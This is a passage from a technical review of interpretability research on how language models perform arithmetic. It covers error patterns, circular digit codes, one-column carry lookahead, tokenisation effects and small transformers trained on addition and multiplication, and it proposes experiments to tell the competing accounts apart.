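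Nikankin and colleagues tested the first explanation by counting the heuristic neurons whose rules fit each problem. On average, the problems the model got wrong had more of these neurons than the ones it got right. They tested the second by adding up all the heuristic neurons' contributions to the right answer's logit, using each neuron's actual activation. The total was slightly higher for the problems the model got right. They conclude that the model fails mainly because its neurons promote the right answer too weakly.

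This is a weak prediction of errors. In all the accounts, late neurons write the answer, so one would expect them to contribute less to the right answer in failed problems, whatever method the model uses. Yet the difference between failed and correct problems was only slight.

The measure also leaves out support for competing answers. Suppose the neurons add 12 to the right answer's score and 10 to the closest competing answer's score in one problem, and 14 and 15 in another. The model gets the first problem right and the second wrong, although the right answer received more support in the second. This may be why the totals differed so little. It could also explain why failed problems had more matching rules, if many of those rules also fit a wrong answer, but nobody has counted the rules that support competing answers.

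The first result rules out the simplest form of the account, in which the model is more likely to get a sum right the more rules the sum matches. The researchers got the second result from activations they recorded on the failed problems, so it describes the failures rather than predicting them. Judging by this test and the earlier knockouts, the labels are better at predicting which knockouts will make the model fail a sum it had answered correctly than which sums the intact model will get wrong.

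### Errors of ten in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J failed on 19.5% of their 10,000 additions. In just over half of these failures, the model answered with a number. These wrong numbers were usually off by exactly 10, with 45.7% too low by that amount and 27.9% too high. In the remaining failures, the model wrote something other than a number, which is outside the scope of any account of addition.

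When GPT-J gets a short sum wrong, it might have failed to carry while combining the two numbers, or it might have combined them correctly and then misread the result. If it dropped carries, the answers that were 10 too low should come mainly from sums such as 36 + 59, in which the last digits add up to 10 or more. In a chi-squared test, such sums were not significantly more common among these errors than among the others.

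Too little data is unlikely to explain the non-significant result, because the figures imply more than 400 answers that were 10 too low. About half of the comparison group consisted of answers that were 10 too high, which a faulty carry would produce mainly in sums that need no carry. A carrying problem should therefore have caused a large difference between the groups. The result is good evidence against dropped carries as the main cause, and some evidence that GPT-J doesn't use the column method taught in schools. It is compatible with partial rules, circles and a rough size estimate, since none of them needs a separate carry.

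Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore looked at how the model turns the result into logits. They selected the 693 neurons with the largest direct effect on the answer. Most of these neurons raise and lower the logits of the number tokens in a periodic pattern across the numbers. A neuron that responds mainly to a wave of a certain period often affects the logits with the same period, although the patterns are more complicated than a simple sine or cosine. The most common dominant period in the model's final logits is 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer also get high logits.

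This fits the errors, but it partly restates them. If a model predicts the last digit reliably and the tens digit less confidently, its logits will have peaks 10 apart, whether it computes the last digit with circles, rules or a lookup table.

To explain why wrong answers are more often too low than too high, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to the logits for each sum. The line almost always sloped downwards, so GPT-J tends to give smaller numbers higher logits. They suggest that this is also why it makes more mistakes with large numbers, but that doesn't follow from the slope alone. If the logits fall by 0.02 for each step upwards, the slope raises the logit of an answer that is 10 too low by 0.2 relative to the right answer, whether the right answer is 30 or 180. Large sums would be harder only if the slope were steeper for them or if the waves separated their candidates less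 clearly. Kantamneni and Tegmark don't test whether the slope predicts which individual sums GPT-J gets wrong.

### Wrong digits in longer additions

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found a similar pattern in Llama 3 8B with a harder task. They gave the model 5,000 sums of seven numbers, each totaling less than 1,000. Most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. For example, the correct answer to 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and the model was more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 834. GPT-4o made similar mistakes when adding 20 numbers.

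For additions of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers differed from the right one in a single digit, and that digit was often not the last one. If the model added positions on a straight number line with some noise, most of its answers would miss by only a little. Such a small miss can also change just one digit, as when 834 replaces 833, so the position of the wrong digit is better evidence than the 80% figure alone.

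In a second task, Llama had to say which of two numbers was larger. The numbers differed in exactly one digit, such as 121 and 171. Llama was right on 94% of pairs that differed in the ones digit, 97% for the tens digit and 92% for the hundreds digit. Numbers that were hundreds apart were no easier to compare than numbers that differed by less than 10. This is surprising if the model has a reliable estimate of size, although it may use that estimate differently when adding.

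Levy and Geva attribute the errors to the model representing each decimal digit with its own circular code, which would let noise change one digit and leave the others intact. Probes that read each digit from its own circle recovered all the digits of about 91% of numbers in Llama, while probes that read the whole number from a single circle recovered fewer than 1%. To test whether the model uses these codes, they gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and reversed the signal for one digit in layer 3. Since 7 and 2 are opposite each other on the circle, reversing the 7 should change the answer to 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer in only 10% to 15% of cases, but came close in about half.

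This supports a digit code but leaves much of the model's behaviour unexplained. If the code is circular, noise should most often change a digit to one of its neighbours, so among the errors, 823 and 843 should be much more common than 883. Independent rules for the ten digits would predict this only if they overlapped. The sums contain more than two numbers, so the model may make mistakes in keeping a running total that it wouldn't make in 36 + 59.

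### Errors that damage brings out in Llama

Undamaged Llama models make few mistakes on two-number sums. Damaging selected neurons produces more, and the accounts make clearer predictions about these.

For example, when Feucht and colleagues switched off Llama's two neurons with period 2, its answers blurred towards neighbouring numbers. The circular account predicts this, because removing the wave with period 2 from the six-wave cosine score makes the two adjacent numbers the closest rivals. But a rule that favours even results would also separate 22 from 21 and 23, so losing it should have a similar effect.

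Different sums with the same answer could separate the two descriptions. A wave over the sum would respond in the same way to 4 + 4 and 3 + 5, since both equal 8. This pair of neurons apparently doesn't, because one fires for two even numbers but neither fires for two odd ones. In this respect the neurons look more like partial rules, even though their outputs lie on a circle. Switching them off should therefore do little harm to 3 + 5, while removing a true wave would harm both sums. Measuring the blurring separately for pairs of odd numbers and pairs of even numbers would test this.

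When only the 28 addition neurons remained active in layer 18, the new mistakes were mostly on sums of two large numbers. Feucht and colleagues attribute this to missing neurons with long periods. Their explanation is plausible, but undamaged models also do worst on these sums, so almost any damage might affect these sums first. A comparison with equally harmful damage of another kind would help test the explanation.

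The size of the errors would help even more. Some of the 28 neurons have a period of 100, so the information they lack may be about the hundreds. If so, the model should answer 85 + 76 with 61 instead of 161, and most of the new errors should be off by exactly 100. If the errors were mostly off by 1 or 10, the missing neurons would have to do something other than supply the hundreds.

### A correct sum and a wrong month

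Some wrong answers come from a step after the addition, such as converting 14 to February in questions about months. Feucht and colleagues grouped the questions into cycles by the size of the sum before this conversion. For months, the first cycle covers sums up to 12, the second covers 13 to 24, and the third covers 25 to 36.

| Task | First cycle | Second cycle | Third cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
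| Months | 100% | 68% | 31% |
| Weekdays | 95% | 88% | 25% |
| Hours | 100% | 81% | 18% |

The model makes almost no mistakes until the answer wraps past December, and then makes more with each cycle. If it moved round a circle of 12 months, passing December would make no difference. The wrong answers are also regular, with probability shifting to months at a constant distance from the right one.

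To find out whether the model had added correctly in the months questions it failed, the researchers copied the result directions from those questions into plain additions. The model then produced the correct sum (30 for "twenty months after October") 63% of the time. The same intervention revealed the sum in only slightly more than 60% of months questions overall, so the failed questions seem to contain the correct sum about as often as the others. The other 37% aren't necessarily failed additions, because the intervention often misses a sum that is probably there.

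This is strong evidence against rotation round a circle of months, and it indicates that most of these failures happen in the conversion. But it can't show whether the model gets 14 from partial rules or decimal circles. It also shows that a wrong final answer doesn't always mean the model added incorrectly.

### Copying activations from a correct run

A model can also get a problem right in one format and wrong in another. Naganna and colleagues gave three Llama models the same problems in symbols, as Python code and as word problems. Accuracy differed most between formats in multiplication. The table gives accuracy on the 2,520 products they tested.

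| Model | Symbols | Python code | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 97% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65% | 90% | 49% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21% | 73% | 48% |

These models can evidently work out many products that they get wrong when the problem is written in symbols. To find out why, Naganna and colleagues copied activations from correct runs in code or words into failed runs in symbols. They used up to 600 problems for each direction and changed activations only at the last position, from layer 16 onwards.

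In Llama 3 8B, some neurons ranked in the top 50 or so of their layer in all three formats. Copying these neurons from a correct run corrected nearly all failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. In division, it corrected about 90% when the correct run was a word problem. The results were less stable when the correct run was code, and got worse as the researchers included more neurons. Copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost nothing.

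Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats use the same circuit and that failures come from how strongly its neurons are active. But the copied activations may already contain the answer. The transfer covers every layer from 16 to the end, and the researchers' own probes can recover the right answer in most cases from layer 19. If so, the transfer could correct the output without showing where the model's original calculation went wrong.

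The neurons' labels make this explanation more likely. Among the shared neurons for addition written in symbols, about 1,800 labels concern the result and about 400 concern just one of the two numbers. Many of the copied neurons therefore respond to the finished result and promote tokens that fit it.

The random control can't show whether the activations repair the calculation or carry the answer, because randomly chosen neurons would do neither. A control with mismatched problems would be more informative, because if activations from 12 × 14 made the model answer 168 to some other product, they would be supplying the answer. Naganna and colleagues define such a control but discuss only the results for matched problems and random neurons.

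Two changes to the experiment would locate the fault more precisely. Researchers could copy only the activations from layers 16 and 17, before the answer becomes readable. If this corrected the failures, the later layers would have completed the sum correctly themselves, and the fault would lie in the information that reaches them. Researchers could also copy activations from a different problem with the same answer, as Stolfo and colleagues did when they located the arithmetic layers. If activations from 25 + 7 repaired a failed 14 + 18 as well as those from a correct run of 14 + 18 did, the neurons would be supplying the answer, 32, rather than improving the calculation.

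### How often numbers and sums occur in training text

If a model has memorised sums, it should do best on those it has seen most often. Levy and Geva cite a 2022 study by Razeghi and colleagues, which found that GPT-J's accuracy on arithmetic correlates with how often the terms occur in its training text. This suggests that the model may rely on memory, but a correlation with the frequency of single terms could also arise without memorisation.

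A model that often reads the number 24 has more opportunity to learn that it is even, ends in 4 and comes just after 23. Any method that uses these facts should work better for 24 than for a rarer number such as 87. Small numbers are also both common and easy to add, which would by itself produce a correlation between how common a number is and how accurately the model adds it. A test of memorisation therefore needs to measure how often the whole sum occurs. If 24 + 87 and 24 + 86 contain equally familiar numbers but only one is common as a sum, memorisation predicts a difference in accuracy, and the other accounts predict little or none.

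Research on number embeddings supports this alternative. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) designed a probe for wave patterns and used it to read numbers from the embeddings of several open models with almost perfect accuracy. The remaining imprecision explains a large part of the models' errors in elementary arithmetic. When the researchers adjusted the embeddings to fit the wave pattern better, the models made fewer mistakes.

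Adjusting the embeddings is more informative than the correlation, because it changes the supposed cause and the errors decrease. This result is hard to explain if the model only recalls stored sums, since moving an embedding closer to a regular wave should then bring no particular benefit. The circular account predicts the improvement most directly, but a model using partial rules would also improve, since many of those rules depend on telling last digits apart. The result would be connected to the correlation in GPT-J if rare numbers have less precise embeddings, but this is still a conjecture.

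Levy and Geva argue against memorisation because Llama 3 8B gets about half of its additions of seven two-digit numbers right. There are about 10<sup>14</sup> such problems, far more than any training text could contain, so the model can't be answering them by recalling whole problems. But it could have memorised short sums and combined them to solve longer ones, since there are only 10,000 additions of two numbers below 100. For short sums, the better evidence against memorisation is that wrong answers cluster at exactly 10 away from the correct answer.

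### Explanations after the fact and predictions in advance

The expectations that researchers tested on undamaged models mostly failed. Nikankin and colleagues considered whether failed problems might have fewer matching rules, but those problems had more. Kantamneni and Tegmark considered whether dropped carries might cause answers that were off by 10, and found no sign of it. If models add months by rotating around a circle, wrapping past December should be no harder, but it is much harder. The only expectation about specific failures that held up was that contributions to the right answer would be weak, and this hardly distinguishes the accounts.

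Most of the remaining explanations were proposed after the errors had been observed. Kantamneni and Tegmark knew that GPT-J's wrong answers were usually off by 10 before they found the period of 10 in its logits, and they fitted the downward slope to explain why low answers were more common. Feucht and colleagues proposed the missing long periods after seeing which sums failed. These explanations may well be correct, but the observations they were based on aren't independent tests of them.

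Predictions about damaged models have been more accurate. Knocking out components in Llama, filtering waves in GPT-2-XL and suppressing features in Claude changed the answers largely as expected from the accounts based on partial rules, circles and separate routes, respectively. But these tests used different models and different kinds of damage, and nobody has tested the accounts against each other on the same sums.

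### An experiment that could separate the accounts

Such a competition could start with a sum that Llama 3.1 8B gets right, such as 36 + 59. Researchers would look for neurons that raise the logit of 95 above those of 94 and 96. This excludes neurons that only estimate the size of the answer, because they barely distinguish adjacent numbers. They would then switch off the selected neurons and measure how much the correct answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer falls in other sums. Measuring the lead instead of counting mistakes provides information from every sum, including those the model still gets right.

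The table shows what should happen if the selected neurons follow a strict rule for results ending in 5, a wave with period 10, a lookup of 6 and 9, or a memory of this one sum.

| Test sum | Last-digit rule | Wave | Lookup | Stored sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 = 95 | Harmed | Harmed | Harmed | Harmed |
| 26 + 49 = 75 | Harmed | Harmed | Harmed | Unharmed |
| 37 + 58 = 95 | Harmed | Harmed | Unharmed | Unharmed |
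| 37 + 59 = 96 | Unharmed | Partly harmed | Unharmed | Unharmed |

The partial harm to 37 + 59 is what a wave that repeats every 10 would produce. Results ending in 6 are 36° from those ending in 5 on this wave, so a neuron centred on 5 fires 0.81 times as strongly for them. Its output also supports answers ending in 6 only 0.81 times as strongly, so its contribution to the right answer is the product, about 65% of the full amount. For results ending in 7, the same calculation gives about 10%. A neuron that followed a strict rule would contribute nothing in either case.

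The researchers would have to write down these figures before running the test, then repeat the test with several hundred starting sums. They should also run it one layer at a time, because a model might look up the last digits in one layer and use a rule or a wave for the result in a later one. As a control, they could switch off other arithmetic neurons, chosen so that doing so harms performance on 36 + 59 equally. If both kinds of damage affected all four test sums about equally, the selected neurons would not be specific enough to support any of the accounts.

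Memorisation needs a further test in which researchers control the training text. *Nothing from Something* (2026) provides a possible design. It trains language models on arithmetic problems that never contain zero, then tests them only on problems that do. Some models first learn from ordinary text, and others from text filtered to remove numbers and arithmetic symbols. One control uses unfiltered text cut to the same length as the filtered text.

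The same method could separate familiarity with a number from familiarity with a sum. One group of models would be trained on text that often includes 68 in ordinary sentences but never includes 26 + 68. A second group's training text would include 26 + 68 many times but rarely include 68 outside arithmetic. Neither group would be trained on 27 + 68. If the models had memorised sums, the second group should do better on 26 + 68 but no better on 27 + 68. If accuracy depended mainly on how precisely a model represents each number, the group with the better representation of 68 should do better on both sums.

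## What happens with longer numbers and harder operations

Almost all of the evidence so far concerns a finite task. There are only 500,500 additions in which both numbers and their sum are single tokens for Llama 3. On these, a good enough set of rules would give the same answers as a general method. Longer numbers should make it possible to tell the two apart, because a general method works at any length, while rules about results such as 158 don't cover 231,234 + 124,514.

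Short sums also don't show what makes column addition difficult. The school method works digit by digit, but Llama 3 processes a number such as 226 as a single token. In short sums it also outputs the whole answer as one token, so it never has to produce the first digit before the last.

### Tokens and carry chains

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) compared models with two kinds of tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B read and write one digit per token, while Llama 3 8B usually groups three digits into one token. Where the grouping starts also matters for numbers whose length isn't a multiple of three.

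| Tokeniser | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 4, 9, 9, 5 | 5, 0, 0, 6 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Groups of three from the right | 4, 995 | 5, 006 | 10, 001 |
| Groups of three from the left | 499, 5 | 500, 6 | 100, 01 |

Grouping digits from the right keeps thousands with thousands. Grouping from the left can break this alignment, as in the last row, where the answer's first token covers different place values from the first tokens of the two numbers. Baeumel and colleagues cite 2024 research by Singh and Strouse, who found that models do arithmetic better when the groups start from the right.

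Neither tokeniser removes the main difficulty, which is that a carry can travel a long way. In 999 + 1, the ones column produces a carry that passes through every other column and creates a new leading digit. The same happens in 4,995 + 5,006:

| | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4 + 5 | 9 + 0 | 9 + 0 | 5 + 6 |
| Column sum | 9 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Carry received | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
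| Written | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the second number were 5,004, the answer would be 9,999. Changing the last digit of the input changes the first digit of the answer from 1 to 9. A person working from the right knows about the carry before reaching the thousands. A language model writes the first digit first, so the forward pass that produces that digit must also compute whether a carry will reach it from the right.

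A column passes on a carry only if its own digits add up to 9. With random digits, this happens in one column out of ten, and in three given neighbouring columns at once in one sum out of a thousand. A model that ignores long carry chains will therefore make few mistakes on ordinary sums, so training does little to correct this.

### Looking one column ahead

Baeumel and colleagues propose that language models look ahead by exactly one column. Let t be the sum of the digits in the next column, and let $c_{max}$ be the largest carry that could reach that column, which is 1 when there are two numbers. The model's guess at the carry is then one of two values:

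$$c \in \left\{\left\lfloor \frac{t}{10} \right\rfloor,\ \left\lfloor \frac{t + c_{max}}{10} \right\rfloor\right\}$$

In 147 + 293, the tens digits sum to 13, so the carry into the hundreds place must be 1 and the answer starts with 4. In 147 + 255, the tens digits sum to 9, so the carry could be 0 or 1. The rule then picks one at random, giving a first digit of 3 or 4, although the correct answer is 402.

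The idea came from linear probes. When Gemma and Mistral were about to write the first digit of a three-digit sum, probes recovered the second digit much better than the third. Accuracy for the third digit stayed below 24% in every layer. In Llama 3, which writes all three digits as one token, probes recovered all three.

To test the rule, the researchers made five sets of 100 sums with different carry patterns. The table gives the accuracy of the first digit.

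| Pattern | Example | Rule | Mistral | Gemma | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Carry from the ones only | 236 + 125 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Tens add up to 9, carry arrives | 246 + 155 | 50% | 77% | 81% | 100% |
| Tens add up to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 50% | 71% | 86% | 100% |

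The rule correctly predicts which sums are difficult for the two models that write one digit at a time, but not how often the models fail on them. The last two sets differ in whether the ones column produces a carry, so a model that ignored that column should average about 50% accuracy across both. Mistral averages 74% and Gemma about 84%, so they must be using some information from the ones column.

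The overall prediction looks more accurate than it is. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the rule gets 97.4% of first digits right. Gemma and Mistral scored 97.1% and 94.6% without a solved example in the prompt, and 98.0% and 97.5% with one. But the calculation treats all 19 possible column sums, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. With random digits, 9 is the most common sum, produced by ten of the 100 digit pairs, so the rule would be right only about 95% of the time.

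A rough estimate of the answer's size would explain the same pattern. When the tens digits add up to 9, the last two columns together contribute between 90 and 108, so the answer is always close to a multiple of 100. A model that estimated 402 as 398 would write 3 instead of 4 as the first digit, but it would still be right more than half the time. Researchers could test the two explanations by comparing 256 + 142 with 189 + 209. Both equal 398, but the tens digits add up to 9 only in the first. A model using the one-column rule should make mistakes only on the first sum, while a model estimating size should make about as many on both.

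Adding more numbers can produce larger carries, so the rule should fail more often. With four numbers, its result is uncertain for nine of the 37 possible column sums, which gives a predicted first-digit accuracy of 87.8%. With eleven numbers, the predicted accuracy is 54%. The researchers found that first-digit accuracy in Gemma and Mistral fell at roughly this rate when the prompt contained a solved example.

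Yet the rule can't fully explain why these models struggle to add several numbers. When they added four numbers without an example, Mistral got the last digit right in 64% of cases and Gemma in 58%. The last digit never receives a carry, so looking ahead would not make it more accurate.

Llama 3 got almost every sum in the five sets right, but it has the same problem with longer numbers, which it splits into three-digit tokens. In 111,382 + 111,634, it has to write 223 before 016, and the 223 depends on a carry from the lower group. Baeumel and colleagues found that Llama's accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply when the hundreds added up to 9 and the carry came from the tens. It did well when the hundreds produced the carry, as in 111,721 + 111,435. They conclude that Llama also looks ahead by only one digit, even though its tokens hold three. But a rough size estimate would also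 explain this result, because the lower groups in the difficult sums always add up to slightly more than 1,000.

### When the tokens make addition modular

The tokeniser also affects what a network learns. Fu and colleagues trained transformers with 300 million parameters to add, starting from random weights and using no ordinary text. In one task, the numbers had up to nine digits and could take up several tokens. In the other, the two numbers and their sum were each a single token from 0 to 999. The researchers trained two networks on each task with each of two optimisers (methods for adjusting a network's weights), AdamW and Muon.

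On the longer numbers, both optimisers led to nearly perfect accuracy on unseen sums and to number vectors with strong waves at periods 2, 5 and 10. Linear probes could recover the remainders for these periods almost perfectly. Fu and colleagues explain this by what the network has to write at each position. If the groups line up, each token of the answer is

$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000$$

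where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the matching groups and $\gamma_i$ is a carry of 0 or 1. In 111,382 + 111,634, for instance, the lower groups add up to 1,016 and the network has to write 016. Splitting a long number into tokens thus turns ordinary addition into a series of modular additions, the task on which toy models learn circles. Waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 fit this task because all three numbers divide 1,000.

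No sum in the single-token task exceeds 999, so sums never wrap round. The training examples would be equally correct modulo 1,000 or modulo 1,111, so they don't favour any particular modulus. The networks represented numbers differently from run to run, and probes for remainders stayed near chance. One AdamW network suddenly learned to answer unseen sums after long memorisation. The other never got all of its training sums right and did no better than chance on new ones. The Muon networks' number representations contained waves, but at periods unrelated to decimal notation. With two runs for each optimiser, the optimiser's effect is hard to separate from chance.

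Two further experiments partly support the explanation. Fu and colleagues gave the same six-digit additions to two networks, one that read numbers in groups of three digits and one that used a single token for most numbers. Only the first developed decimal waves, though the second also had far more number tokens to learn, which may have contributed to the difference. They then changed the number base. Training in base 15 produced codes for remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15, but training in base 16 produced no usable remainders, although its digits also wrap round. The researchers attribute this to 16 not being a product of smaller coprime numbers (numbers with no common divisor above 1), so the task doesn't split into smaller independent ones. Modular pressure alone evidently doesn't guarantee the circles found in base 10.

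The single-token results matter most for the debate about Llama 3. They show that similar networks trained on the same short sums can develop different internal codes, so even perfect answers on such sums would be weak evidence of how a network computes them. Llama's decimal circles may come from ordinary text, from longer numbers, or from both. Pretraining on text seems to help with long addition. A network trained on normal text learned six- and nine-digit sums faster than one trained on text in which random numbers had replaced the originals.

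### Small networks that learn to carry

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, studied how a network handles carries. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two five-digit numbers, with one token per digit, on 1.8 million of the ten billion possible problems. The network wrote the answer from left to right and computed each digit largely separately.

For a digit in the middle of the answer, three attention heads each look at a different column:

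1. The first column is the digit's own, and the network needs the last digit of its sum, which has ten possible values.
2. The next column to the right either produces a carry, adds up to 9, or does neither.
3. The column after that either produces a carry or doesn't.

This gives 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, few enough for the MLP to store the right digit for each. Quirke and Barez think it does this but didn't test this step. The procedure is exact for carries that start within two columns. It works for 45 + 55, where the carry passes through one column, but not reliably for 445 + 555, where it passes through two. Quirke and Barez predicted this weakness from the mechanism and then confirmed it. Few studies of large models have done the same for undamaged networks.

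A larger network with the right training data can do better. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained 46 networks, mostly with two or three layers, on numbers of 5 to 15 digits. They added many examples with long chains of carries or borrows to the training data. Of these networks, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes in a million problems, and the researchers report correct answers to sums such as 555,555,555 + 444,444,448. Most of the networks trained only on subtraction did not reach this accuracy.

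The accurate networks handle writing from left to right by tracking which carries are uncertain. They classify each column as producing a carry (1), not producing one (0), or uncertain (U) because its digits add up to 9. Quirke and colleagues describe a procedure in which the networks then combine neighbouring columns from left to right. A column marked 1 or 0 keeps its value, while one marked U takes the value of the column to its right.

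In 4,995 + 5,006, the columns are U, U, U and 1. The digits in each of the first three columns sum to 9, so those columns produce a carry only if they receive one. The ones column sums to 11, which sends a carry through all three, so the answer starts with 1. If the second number were 5,004, the ones column would also sum to 9, but it would count as 0 because no carry can reach it, and the answer would start with 9.

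The evidence that the networks use such a procedure is fairly strong. Quirke and colleagues found the required parts in all 27 accurate networks that could add. In one five-digit network, they kept 48 of 152 components and set the others to their averages, which preserved 94% of the accuracy on addition. Keeping a random set of the same size preserved none. With a harsher ablation method, the 48 components preserved only 62%, so they may not be the complete circuit.

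A transformer can learn to carry across many columns in one direction, but these networks did so only after researchers deliberately filled their training data with long carry chains. The circuits also process the columns at particular positions in the prompt. A network trained on 15-digit numbers therefore has a general method for any carry pattern within that length, but the method is not guaranteed to work with a sixteenth digit.

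### Why the middle digits of a product are hard

In multiplication, a single digit of the answer can depend on many pairs of digits. The table shows the columns of 8,331 × 5,015 = 41,779,965 and which digits a small transformer learned to write in an experiment on such products.

| Place | Digit products added there | Total with carry | Digit | Learned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 1 | 5 | 5 | Early |
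| Tens | 2 | 16 | 6 | Early |
| Hundreds | 3 | 19 | 9 | Later |
| Thousands | 4 | 49 | 9 | Never |
| Ten thousands | 3 | 27 | 7 | Never |
| Hundred thousands | 2 | 17 | 7 | Never |
| Millions | 1 | 41 | 1 | Never |
| Ten millions | 0 | 4 | 4 | Early |

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, written with the ones digit first so that carries ran in the direction of writing. It got about 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of the complete answers. A 12-layer network did no better. Each middle digit depends on its own products and on a carry from all the lower places, and the networks did not learn this long-range connection through standard training.

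Two changes to the training solved the problem without changing the basic architecture. In the first, the training examples initially included written intermediate results, and the researchers removed eight tokens of these after every pass through the data. By the end, the examples contained only the two numbers and the answer, and the network got every test product right. In the second, the network also had to predict each column's total, such as 49 for the thousands, which raised accuracy to 99%. The same small network can therefore represent a working method, so the usual failure is one of learning.

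In the first successful network, the attention heads of the first layer select pairs of digits and store information about them at earlier positions in the prompt. The second layer retrieves the pairs needed for each answer digit. The final layer represents the ten digits with waves of periods 10, 5 and 2. Six wave terms fit these representations almost perfectly, but this is a weak test with only ten digits to fit. The wave pattern was absent from the network that failed, so it accompanies the working method, but the gathering of digit pairs seems to explain more about why the method works.

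*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, reports the same weakness in larger models, citing a 2024 study in which they struggled most with the middle digits of products. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication itself does not require connections between distant digits. With the digit products arranged in a grid, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and 321 parameters are enough. The point about multiplication is fair, but language models normally receive numbers in a single row, where the relevant digits are far apart.

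### Written working and calculators

Large models have improved considerably at these tasks. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), GPT-5.5 answered 98.5% of four-digit multiplications correctly with no filler text before its answer.

*AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that long addition was still unreliable in the models it tested, which included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, except for Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which lets the model run a program. Most of the models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. The scoring was lenient, counting an answer as correct if any number in the response was the right sum.

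Such scores don't measure what a model can do in one pass, because models like GPT-5 can work through a problem before they answer. To add 4,995 and 5,006, a model can first write that 5 + 6 is 11, then that 9 + 0 + 1 is 10, and so on. Each new token comes from a new pass, which can use everything the model has already written. The carry is in the text, so no single pass has to follow it through four columns. The model can do every step with the same mechanism it uses for 36 + 59, whether that consists of partial rules, circles or separate routes.

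Even when a model writes out its working, small error rates compound over many steps. If it gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete only 82% of the sums without a mistake. At 99.9% per step, it will complete 98%. A model that fails at 20-digit sums may therefore still have a nearly perfect method for each column.

Ben Slama and Armetta (2026), in *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, take this approach to multiplication. They train Llama 3.2 3B to write out every step in words. For 5,847 × 2, it should write that 7 × 2 is 14, keep the 4, carry the 1, and then add that 1 to 4 × 2. They also let the model call an external calculator, which often gave perfect results on simple tasks. As they point out, using a calculator doesn't teach the model the algorithm. The model only copies the numbers into the request and the result into its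 answer, and its weights stay the same.

Training on written steps, by contrast, changes the weights and can also change the one-pass mechanism, as it did in the network that learned multiplication while the steps were gradually removed. To find out whether this has happened in a language model, researchers would have to test it on the same problems before and after training, without letting it write any steps, and compare the circuits. Better answers with written steps would not be enough evidence, because the one-pass mechanism could still be the same.

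### What the accounts predict for longer numbers

Researchers developed the accounts of short sums to explain answers that fit in one token. The table shows to what extent they also explain the failures described here.

| Account | Long carry chains | Middle digits of long products |
|---|---|---|
| Partial rules | Predicts mistakes on rare patterns, but not which patterns | Silent |
| Circles | Silent on how the model finds the carry | Silent |
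| Separate routes | Predicts wrong first digits when the sum is close to a boundary | Silent |
| Memorised sums | Wrongly predicts failure on almost all long sums | Wrongly predicts failure on most digits |

The one-column rule resembles a heuristic in Nikankin and colleagues' sense because it is simple, usually right, and wrong for a specific class of sums. But it is a single rule that applies at every position, and one would not expect it from their list of ranges, remainders and digit patterns. They had warned that models with one token per digit might do arithmetic differently.

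The carry is a particular problem for circles. On a circle with period 10, 5 + 6 has the same angle as 0 + 1, so the angle gives the digit to write but not the carry. A model would have to get the carry from a longer wave or a straight line, and both barely separate numbers such as 398 and 402. A model that relied on such a wave should make most of its mistakes where the sum is close to a multiple of 100, but this prediction depends on an assumption about size that isn't part of the Clock algorithm.

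The most specific explanation of the pattern in Gemma and Mistral is that they compute the last digit and the rough size by separate routes. In a model that writes 402 as one token, such as Llama 3, an exact last digit can correct an imprecise estimate, which would explain why Llama 3 does well on the same sums. A model that writes the 4 first can't use this correction unless it has already worked out the 2, and the probes showed little sign that it has. However, the evidence for the two routes comes mainly from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and nobody has traced them in Gemma or Mistral.
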